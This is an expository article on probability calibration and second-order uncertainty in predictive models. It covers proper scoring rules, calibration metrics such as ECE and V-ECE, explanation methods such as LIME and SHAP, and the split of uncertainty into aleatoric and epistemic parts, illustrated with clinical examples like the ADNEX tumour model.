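# Probability calibration and second-order uncertainty in predictive models and their explanations

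## Predicted probabilities, uncertainty about them, and explanations

A probabilistic predictive model takes a description of a case and returns the probability of an event, such as a tumour being malignant or rain falling tomorrow. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 30% of the cases given a 30% risk have the event. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about the probability itself, meaning how far the 30% may be from the correct probability for a particular case. Both are important in medicine, where a doctor may operate on or refer a patient because the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

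### One prediction, two situations

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. For a certain scan it returns 50%. The scans with that prediction may be an ambiguous group, in which every scan is ambiguous and nobody could do better than a coin toss. Or they may be a mixed group, in which half clearly call for a cast and half clearly do not, but the model cannot tell which are which.

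The two groups differ in their true conditional probability, usually written p(y=1|x), where x is the inputs (the scan) and y is the outcome (1 for a cast, 0 for none). This probability is the share of all conceivable patients with exactly the inputs x for whom y = 1. It is 0.5 for every scan in the ambiguous group, while in the mixed group it is 1 for half of the scans and 0 for the rest. Nobody observes it directly, because a given scan normally appears only once, with one label. The model's output, h(x), is an estimate of it.

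Calibration does not distinguish an ambiguous group from a mixed one. Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, state the formal condition as P(y=1 | h(x)=α) = α for every value α that the model can return. If 1,000 patients have scans with a prediction of 50%, about 500 of them will need a cast whether the group is ambiguous or mixed, so the prediction is calibrated in both cases. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) explain in *Experts Don't Cheat* that this happens because a calibrated prediction has to equal only the average of the true probabilities over the cases that the model groups together. In their example, a model may return 50% for heads because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases.

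An estimate of 50% is the best anyone could give for patients in the ambiguous group, but it is wrong by 50 percentage points for every patient in the mixed group, where a better model or a more experienced radiologist could correct it.

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true probability. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the toss, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, classify clinicians' disagreement over how to label the same sample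 as aleatoric.

A second-order distribution can represent this distinction because it assigns probabilities to the possible values of the predicted probability. For the ambiguous group, the correct distribution puts all its weight on 0.5. For the mixed group, it puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1. Both distributions average to 0.5, so the difference is lost when a model reports only that average as a single probability.

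A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Over a group of cases, the variance of the outcome is the average of p(1 − p), which is aleatoric, plus the variance of p, which is epistemic. For a given total variance, more of one kind of uncertainty means less of the other.

| Scans with a 50% prediction | True probabilities | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
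| Ambiguous group | 0.5 for all | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mixed group | 0 for half, 1 for half | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A group in between | 0.3 for half, 0.7 for half | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The total never changes. With one label per scan, we can learn only the total from the outcomes, but two independent labels per scan, for instance from two doctors, are enough to distinguish the groups.

### A disputed pair of words

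The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than it looks in the table. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves point out that it depends on the setting. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may be separable once a second is added. For example, an X-ray from another angle might resolve an ambiguous scan. But adding a measurement tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data.

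Researchers disagree more sharply about the epistemic half. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a belief split between two certain answers, which is the belief the mixed group calls for. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the candidate answers, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of answers that remain possible, it is close to zero, because only two are left. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that another two popular definitions cannot both hold. One defines epistemic uncertainty as the information that knowing the right model would give about the outcome, and the other defines it as the uncertainty that vanishes as training data grow. The proof constructs a case in which no amount of ordinary data reduces the uncertainty but one observation of a different kind removes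 it.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Defenders of the distinction, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) recounts, answer that it is sound if one specifies which can change among the amount of data, the inputs and the class of models. The debate continues, and in November 2026 *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* again found substantial variation in how papers define epistemic uncertainty.

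For risk prediction, a narrow definition of epistemic uncertainty is mostly sufficient. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, defines it so that someone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have none left about that case, however random the outcome. This definition is also practical, because the true probabilities vary by a definite amount among cases with the same prediction, so a model's stated spread can be right or wrong.

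### Ranking patients and stating their risks

Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is how well a model ranks cases with the event above cases without it. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Among all pairs of one patient who had the event and one who did not, the AUROC is the share in which the model gave the patient with the event the higher risk, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a ranking no better than chance.

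Suppose ten patients come in with a sore wrist and two turn out to need a cast. A model gives those two a risk of 90% and the other eight a risk of 60%. It ranks both patients who need a cast above all the others, so its AUROC is 1. But the risks add up to 6.6 expected casts when only two are needed, and a clinic that puts a cast on everybody at or above 50% would put one on all ten. If every risk were divided by ten, the AUROC would still be 1, but the expected number of casts would fall to 0.66 and the clinic would put a cast on nobody. A model that gives all ten patients a risk of 20% is calibrated on this group but has an AUROC of 0.5.

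The values of predicted probabilities matter because decisions depend on them. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often choose the more extensive operation when the estimated risk is at least 10%. At a risk of exactly 10%, there are nine benign tumours for every malignant one, so this threshold implies that the benefit of the operation for a woman with cancer is nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold and be advised against the operation she needed.

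### Scoring a probability

Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score that now bears his name. A bad grading scheme tempts forecasters to report something other than what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted one that nobody could play. For a yes-or-no event the modern version is (p − y)², averaged over cases, where p is the forecast and y is 1 or 0. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own scale ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

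It works for a simple reason. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), the aleatoric variance from the table. The other term is zero only when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability honestly. Brier wrote that a forecaster who overstates his confidence under this score "is fooling nobody but himself". With the absolute error |p − y|, by contrast, a true probability of 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.3 + 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster does best by declaring the event impossible.

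A scoring rule is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of this to John McCarthy in 1956. Log loss, the other common example, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum, while log loss is 4.6 and has no maximum. Two proper rules can therefore rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Van Calster and colleagues call AUROC only semi-proper, because the true probabilities maximise it but so does any other set of numbers in the same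 order.

Proper scores reward both ranking and calibration. In the wrist example, the model with the perfect ranking and risks of 90% and 60% has a Brier score of 0.29, while the model that gives everyone 20% has a better score of 0.16. Proper scores do not distinguish the ambiguous group from the mixed group, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. That is the best attainable score for the ambiguous group, but a perfect model would score 0 in the mixed group. As Johnson and colleagues note, we generally do not know how random the process itself is, so we cannot tell from a score how much improvement is still possible.

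### How explanations use the probabilities

Many models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, and explanation methods try to show what a particular prediction depended on. The methods most relevant here query the model with changed inputs and build the explanation from the probabilities it returns.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as patches of an image. It then makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the model's probability for each copy. It fits a linear model with few terms to those probabilities, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. If the probability of a cast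 falls steeply whenever the patch with a dark line across the bone is greyed out, that patch gets a large positive coefficient.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) apply them under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, with the inputs as players. The method starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, and credits each input with the change in the expected prediction. Because the order can affect an input's credit, the method averages the credit over all orders.

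Take a model with two inputs, a visible fracture line and the patient's age. Its average prediction is 20%, and for this patient it returns 50%. Suppose the expected prediction is 40% with only the fracture line known and 25% with only the age known. If the line comes first, it earns 20 points and age earns 10. If age comes first, it earns 5 and the line earns 25. The Shapley values are the averages, 22.5 points for the line and 7.5 for age, and together they account for the full 30 points between 20% and 50%. For M inputs the general formula is

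φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The number of sets doubles with each additional input, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change to the inputs that would change the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* set out the method in 2017. It searches for an input x′ that stays near the original x and brings the model's output close to a chosen target y′. The search minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model, d measures distance, and λ is increased until the output is close enough to the target. In an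 example on diabetes, the target was a risk score of 0.5, and one woman's explanation was that her score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3.

These procedures use the model's probabilities and no real outcomes. Shapley values have to add up to the model's predicted risk whether or not that risk is right, and a counterfactual aimed at 0.5 stops where the model returns 0.5, though patients' actual risk there may not be 50%. For a given model and scan, each method would give the same explanation whether the scan belonged to the ambiguous group or the mixed one. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) stresses that LIME adds some uncertainty of its own, partly because it works from a sample of altered inputs.

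### The question of stability

If a hospital rebuilds its model on another year's patients, or only with a different random seed, the same patient may get a different risk estimate or a different explanation for it. Calibration and second-order uncertainty each seem to help with this problem, but it is not obvious how much.

Two calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities, because each has to match the observed frequencies only on average over groups, and each model forms its own groups. In the mixed group, a model that gives every scan 50% is calibrated, and so is one that correctly gives half of them 0% and the other half 100%. A patient's probability could therefore go from 50% to 100% between two versions of the software, even though both are calibrated. A second-order distribution could at least warn that the 50% might change, though the warning would not prevent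 the change. Whether the spreads that models report are good enough to give this warning is a separate question.

The evidence includes mathematical results that establish what any method can learn from a given kind of label, and benchmark experiments that compare methods on data where researchers know more about the truth than a hospital would. The most direct measurements of instability come from studies that retrain one clinical model many times and compare the versions' predictions for the same patients. Records of clinical models in use show whether calibration lasts once the patients change, and experiments with doctors test whether a stated uncertainty changes their decisions.

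## How calibration is defined and measured

The condition P(y=1 | h(x)=α) = α requires the event rate to match the prediction at every value the model returns. People who evaluate medical models sometimes accept a weaker requirement and sometimes want a stricter one. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) sorts the possible requirements into four increasingly strict levels.

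| Level | What has to match | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk and the overall event rate | Ratio of observed to expected events, or the calibration intercept |
| Weak | The average, and also the spread of the risks | Calibration intercept and slope |
| Moderate | The event rate and the prediction, at each predicted risk | Calibration plot |
| Strong | The event rate and the prediction, for each combination of inputs | Rarely possible |

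### Intercept and slope

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, does not achieve even mean calibration in some populations. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated it on 894 women recruited after the model was developed. Of these, 434 had a malignant tumour, but the predicted risks added up to only about 353. The ratio of observed to expected events was 1.23, so the predicted risks were too low on average.

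The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The R package CalibrationCurves fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions,

logit P(y=1) = α + ζ · logit(p),

where p is the model's prediction. The calibration slope is ζ. The intercept is the value of α when ζ is fixed at 1, so that the correction can only move all the risks up or down together. For ADNEX it was 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.25. If that shift held for everybody, women with a predicted risk of 10% would really have had a risk of about 20%.

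The slope shows whether the predicted risks are spread too widely. With α = 0 and a slope of 0.5, the event rate is 75% among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, and 25% among those with a predicted risk of 10%. Overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data, typically produces a slope below 1. In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, a model developed on 100 patients had a slope of 0.80 when they tested it on 10,000 new patients, even though the model had the correct form. A model of the same form developed on 10,000 patients had a slope of 1.00. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1, so the spread of its predicted risks was about right, although the risks were too low.

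An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the training data don't show that a logistic regression is well calibrated, because fitting it in the standard way always produces those values, even if the model leaves out something important. In another of the simulations, the event depended on the logarithm of one input, but the model used the input itself. The intercept and slope were perfect on the 10,000 training patients, and only a more flexible curve showed that some predicted risks were too high and others too low.

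### Moderate calibration is attainable, strong calibration is not

Moderate calibration is the ordinary definition, and it comes with a useful guarantee about decisions. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t. Net benefit, a common measure of how useful this is, takes the share of patients who are treated and have the event, and subtracts the share treated unnecessarily, weighted by t/(1 − t). At the 10% threshold used with ADNEX, the weight is 1/9. In a moderately calibrated model, a fraction p of the patients with prediction p have the event, so treating them contributes, per patient,

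p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is never negative for patients at or above the threshold and always negative for those below it. Following the model is therefore at least as good, on average, as treating everyone or treating no one. Van Calster and colleagues prove this and point out that weak calibration does not guarantee it.

A strongly calibrated model would be better still, because its predicted risks would be correct for every combination of inputs. But Van Calster and colleagues consider this utopian. The model's form would have to be exactly correct, including every nonlinear effect and every interaction between inputs. Even then, estimation from limited data tends to make the predicted risks too extreme. Clinics also measure the inputs with error, and the errors differ between settings.

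Even if a model had strong calibration, no one could confirm it. The simulations used four inputs with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. Among 100 patients, many combinations occurred only once, so their observed event rates were either 0% or 100%. Even with 10,000 patients each for development and testing, the event rates of the combinations did not match the predictions. With 10 million each, they matched almost perfectly. A single continuous input, such as a blood measurement, can give every patient a different combination.

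A model that assigns a 50% probability to every scan in the mixed group of X-rays is calibrated only in the moderate sense. Machine-learning researchers use the term "grouping loss" for how far it falls short of strong calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues connect this shortfall to epistemic uncertainty.

### Subgroups and single patients

Evaluators can test somewhat more than moderate calibration by checking calibration within subgroups. Suppose a model gives 200 women a 30% risk of cancer, and 60 of them have it. The prediction is calibrated for the whole group, but if 50 of the 100 women past menopause and 10 of the 100 before it had cancer, it would be badly wrong for both subgroups. Van Calster and colleagues drew separate calibration plots for ADNEX by menopausal status for this reason.

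Multicalibration formalizes this idea by requiring a model to be calibrated within every group in a large, specified collection of groups, which may overlap. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the requirements stronger than ordinary calibration. It is hard to check because each further division leaves fewer patients in a group, which makes the group's event rate less certain.

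Calibration cannot usefully be assessed for one person. A woman with a predicted risk of 30% either has cancer or doesn't, and both outcomes are compatible with 30%, as they would be with 5% or 80%. Even strong calibration is a claim about everyone who shares her inputs, and another measurement might divide that group further. Whether she has one correct risk at all is a separate dispute. A hospital that says its model is calibrated is therefore making a claim about its patients as a group, and saying much less about any one of them.

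### Splitting the Brier score

A model that gives every patient the overall event rate is moderately calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. The Brier score penalises both miscalibration and this failure to distinguish between patients, and Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into terms that measure each separately.

Let F be the forecast, Y the outcome, and C the event rate among cases with the same forecast. The error F − Y is the sum of F − C and C − Y. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, 2(F − C)(C − Y), but this averages to zero, because F − C is constant among cases with the same forecast and C − Y averages to zero there. That leaves

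E[(F − Y)²] = E[(F − C)²] + E[(C − Y)²].

The last term is the variance of the outcome among cases with the same forecast, averaged over all forecasts. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) completes the derivation with the law of total variance, by which this term equals Var(Y) − Var(C). The result is

Brier score = E[(F − C)²] − Var(C) + Var(Y) = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

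Reliability is the average squared gap between forecasts and event rates, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is how much the event rate varies between cases with different forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on the overall event rate, so it is the same for every model on the same data.

Suppose 40 of 200 patients have the event. A model predicts a 10% risk for 100 of the patients and a 30% risk for the other 100, but 20 events occur in each group.

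| Forecasts | Events | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for 100, 30% for 100 | 20 and 20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 20% for all 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10% for 100, 30% for 100 | 10 and 30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The model in the top row passes every test of mean calibration. It predicts 40 events, 40 occur, and its intercept is 0. But each forecast is off by 10 percentage points, so the reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. Both groups have the same event rate, so the resolution and the calibration slope are both 0. This model is worse than predicting 20% for everyone. By the standard in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability, as in the bottom row, where the same forecasts match the event rates.

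*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score, including log loss, splits in the same way. But neither the scores nor the split distinguishes the ambiguous group of X-rays from the mixed one.

### Diagrams and summary numbers

A reliability diagram, usually called a calibration plot in medical papers, shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed event rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The traditional method sorts patients into five or ten groups by predicted risk and plots one point for each group. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve to the individual outcomes, for instance with loess, which fits many small local regressions. The curve for ADNEX was almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk over nearly its whole range.

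Machine-learning papers more often report a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It divides the predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |ȳₘ − p̄ₘ|,

where nₘ of the N cases fall in bin m, ȳₘ is their event rate and p̄ₘ their average prediction. The integrated calibration index (ICI) replaces the bins with a smooth curve. As *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index* defines it, it is the average absolute difference, over all patients, between the prediction and the curve's height at that prediction. Two related measures, E50 and E90, give the median and the 90th percentile of those differences. The estimated calibration index averages the squared differences instead.

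All of these measures depend on how the predictions are binned or smoothed, a choice separate from the model. In the top row of the table, ECE is 0.10 if the two groups are in separate bins. If one wide bin holds all 200 patients, the average prediction and the event rate are both 20%, so ECE is 0. The ICI doesn't use bins, but its value depends on the smoother.

### Why ECE is biased

Wide bins can hide miscalibration, as in that example, but narrow bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Chance alone moves the event rate in a bin away from the prediction, and because ECE takes absolute values, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. If a model's predicted risks are all close to 20% and exactly right, its true calibration error is zero, but its ECE will average about 0.03 with 100 patients in each bin and about 0.10 with ten. Even with 10,000 patients in 15 equal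 bins, it would average about 0.012.

That noise is large compared with the errors researchers want to detect. Berta and colleagues put the median true calibration error at 0.012 in a benchmark of 176 yes-or-no classifiers.

With a fixed set of bins, ECE misses errors that cancel within a bin, however many patients there are. Berta and colleagues describe ECE as inconsistent, meaning that it may never reach the true value even with more data. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proves that it does converge, but the two positions are compatible because the proof requires the true calibration curve to have limited steepness and the bins to become ever narrower, with plenty of data in each.

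One proposed correction adapts the bins to the data. Another subtracts an estimate of the noise, though the version Berta and colleagues tested works only for squared error. Smooth ECE replaces bins with a moving average whose width is set automatically. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting, so none of these methods can be free of bias in every case.

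Their own estimator, V-ECE, is biased, but in a known direction. In the table, replacing the forecasts of 10% and 30% with the observed 20% lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16, and this improvement of 0.01 is exactly the reliability term. So one can estimate miscalibration by learning a correction on part of the data and measuring how much it improves the score on the rest. A learned correction cannot beat the ideal one on average, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true error. Berta and colleagues extend the method from squared error to the absolute error that ECE is meant to measure.

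One study compared estimators on classifiers whose true calibration error was known. To create them, it learned a realistic calibration curve from each real classifier's outcomes, then drew new labels at random from that curve. Most estimators that fitted the curve and measured the error on the same cases overestimated the absolute error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the variants of V-ECE. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the squared error. However, the simpler ECE with bins holding equal numbers of cases was statistically tied with the default V-ECE on absolute error for yes-or-no outcomes. Estimators that reuse the same cases were also better at ranking models by absolute error.

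### How much data an estimate needs

No amount of data is enough to measure calibration without assumptions about the calibration curve. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that some continuous curves leave every estimator wrong by a fixed amount even with infinite data. These curves rise and fall so rapidly that calibration at one predicted value gives no information about calibration at neighbouring values.

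One solution is to assume a limit on the total rise and fall of the curve. This is reasonable if higher predictions always go with higher event rates, because the curve then rises by at most 1 in total. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases, so halving it takes 16 times as many cases. The other solution is to add a little random noise to the model's outputs, which makes the curve smooth whatever its original shape. The bound then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Noise on a scale of about 0.016 hardly changed the AUROC in three classification tasks.

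Ciosek and colleagues needed about 10 million cases to certify calibration error to within one or two percentage points. They also tested ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) on four artificial calibration curves. It was highly competitive on three, but on the fourth its estimation error stayed large however much data they added. A user can't tell from the ECE value alone which situation applies.

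Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, improved the rate substantially. The noise makes the curve so smooth that a polynomial of modest degree fits it almost exactly. The error of the estimate then shrinks nearly as fast as 1/√n, a rate at which halving the error takes about four times as many cases. They prove that no method can beat 1/√n for the second-order version of the problem, which also covers the model's stated uncertainty. The result applies only to the model with noise added, and the guarantee weakens as the noise gets smaller. Another drawback in a clinic is that the same patient could get a slightly different risk each time the model ran.

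Confidence intervals are also difficult to construct because the absolute value has a kink at zero, where a calibrated model lies, and standard methods assume there is no kink. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) smooths the kink to construct intervals valid in large samples.

### What to report

Medical studies don't have 10 million patients, but they rarely need a guarantee that holds for every possible calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues recommended at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate the calibration intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each to estimate a flexible curve. In their simulations with smaller samples, the estimated curve for a perfectly correct model was often far from the diagonal.

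*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025, gives the most detailed current advice, with ADNEX as its example. It examines 32 measures and lists four items as essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. ECE is not among them. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot with confidence intervals because one model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones, and a single number shows neither the direction of the errors nor the risk levels at which they occur.

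They also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which was a standard check in medical papers for decades. It tests whether grouped data could come from a perfectly calibrated model. In a small study, the test may miss serious miscalibration, and researchers may then wrongly report that the model is calibrated. In a very large study, it will reject a model for a trivial error.

A full calibration plot is less important when researchers test a model on the population they developed it for. The observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope can then be enough, with the slope as the main sign of overfitting. Proper scores such as the Brier score are more useful for choosing between models on the same data. Showing that one model is better calibrated than another often takes more patients than checking the calibration of either alone.

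## Representing second-order uncertainty, and what single labels cannot teach

A second-order distribution can express the difference between the ambiguous and the mixed group of X-rays, which calibration plots and proper scores do not show. But according to an old argument, a person making a single decision doesn't need a second-order distribution.

### Whether the spread matters

Suppose a bet on a scan pays £100 if the patient turns out to need a cast. If the true probability is p, the bet is worth £100 × p on average. If p is itself uncertain, the bet is worth £100 times the mean of p, which is £50 for a scan from either group. Similarly, if treating a patient brings a benefit B when the event is coming and a harm C when it is not, the expected gain is pB − (1 − p)C. This is linear in p, so only the mean of p matters. The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1954 that anyone who attaches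 probabilities to probabilities can average them into one ordinary probability and use that to decide.

Jessica Hullman gives the machine-learning version in a statistics blog post, *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*. If models are judged only by average loss, a single probability per case is enough, and people who act on a calibrated prediction alone can't do better than to treat it as the true probability. She still thinks the spread is useful for telling others what one believes and for working out why a model failed.

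The objection holds for a single bet made with no chance to learn anything first, but it fails for two bets on the same probability. Compare a fair coin with a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The chance of heads on one toss is 50% for both coins, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. In general, if p is a coin's unknown probability of heads, the chance of two heads in a row is the mean of p², which equals the square of p's mean plus p's variance.

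The spread also determines how far new evidence should move an estimate. The usual distribution for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and each observed event adds 1 to a while each non-event adds 1 to b. The flat Beta(1, 1) and the concentrated Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 50%, but after three events in a row, the mean of the flat one moves to 80% and that of the concentrated one to 51.5%.

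The spread also determines whether more evidence is worth gathering. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true probability. This is zero for a scan from the ambiguous group, but for one from the mixed group the expected Brier score would fall from 0.25 to 0, so a second opinion may be worth getting. This is fully consistent with Savage's averaging. The spread matters because one must decide whether to investigate further before deciding whether to treat.

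A more radical reply is to stop averaging over the second-order distribution. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of red in the unknown urn can explain this, because red and black would both need a probability below 50%. Strict followers of expected utility call the preference a mistake. Others consider it a reasonable response to ambiguity, and some of them replace the second-order distribution with something weaker.

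### Sets of probabilities

A credal set contains the probabilities that someone considers possible, without weighting them. For a scan known to be ambiguous, it contains only 0.5, while for a scan that a model has no basis for classifying, it may be the whole range from 0 to 1. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, call a learner that uses such sets a Levi agent, after the decision theorist Isaac Levi, who defended basing decisions on them.

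Those who favour sets argue that distributions express ignorance badly. A flat distribution on one scale is not flat on another. If all log-odds between −4 and 4 are equally likely, 55% of the weight falls on risks between 10% and 90%. If all risks in the same range are equally likely, 83% does. So a modeller who uses a flat distribution over a model's parameters to express complete ignorance ends up with definite opinions about each patient's risk, and stronger opinions about some patients than others.

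But a set of probabilities may not determine the best decision. Suppose a woman's risk of ovarian cancer, p, is between 5% and 20%, and the threshold for extensive surgery, t, is 10%. The net benefit formula, (p − t)/(1 − t), gives surgery a value of −0.06 at the bottom of the range and +0.11 at the top. Surgery is the wrong choice if only the worst outcome counts. It is the right choice if the aim is to minimise the largest possible regret, because wrongly withholding surgery could lose 0.11 and wrongly performing it only 0.06. Hofman and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to split the uncertainty of a credal set into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Most work in machine learning represents second-order uncertainty with distributions instead.

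### Where the distributions come from

A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution over its parameters, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, and updates it with the training data by Bayes' rule. Each set of coefficients implies a particular risk for a patient, so the updated distribution over coefficients, called the posterior, also gives a distribution over that patient's risk. For a neural network with millions of weights, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction many times and treats the results as a sample.

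Ensembles are simpler. A deep ensemble is several copies of a network trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In a bootstrap ensemble, each copy also gets its own resample of the data. The members' predictions for a patient serve as the second-order distribution.

Both approaches need many predictions per patient, and ensembles also need many rounds of training. Evidential deep learning avoids this repetition by having one network output the second-order distribution directly. For a yes-or-no outcome, the network returns the two numbers a and b of a Beta distribution. For more than two classes, it returns the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta. The sum a + b works like the number of past cases the estimate is based on. Beta(3, 7) and Beta(300, 700) both have a mean of 30%, but their standard deviations are 14 and 1.4 percentage points.

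### Splitting the uncertainty

The variance split from the X-ray groups works for any second-order distribution. Suppose the three members of an ensemble give a patient risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, so the total variance of the outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The aleatoric part is the mean of p(1 − p),

(0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16)/3 = 0.19,

and the epistemic part is the variance of the three risks,

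(0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06.

Machine-learning papers on classification more often use entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

S(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a binary prediction is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1 bit. For an ensemble whose mean prediction is 0.5, the total uncertainty is the entropy of that mean, or 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the mean of the members' entropies, 0.81 bits in this example. The remaining 0.19 bits are the epistemic part, or mutual information, which measures how much we would learn about which member is right by observing the outcome.

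Hofman and colleagues (2025) show that both splits follow from the same method, which starts with a proper scoring rule. The total uncertainty is the expected score of the mean prediction, the aleatoric part is the expected score of someone who knows the true probability, and the epistemic part is the difference. The Brier score gives the variances and log loss gives the entropies. Zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess at the outcome and 0 for a right one, gives a third split. With a mean of 0.5, any guess is wrong half the time, so the total is 50%. Someone who knew which member was right would be wrong 20%, 50% or 20% of the time, depending on the member. The average, 30%, is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 20% is epistemic.

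| Scoring rule | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (variance) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 24% |
| Log loss (entropy, in bits) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 19% |
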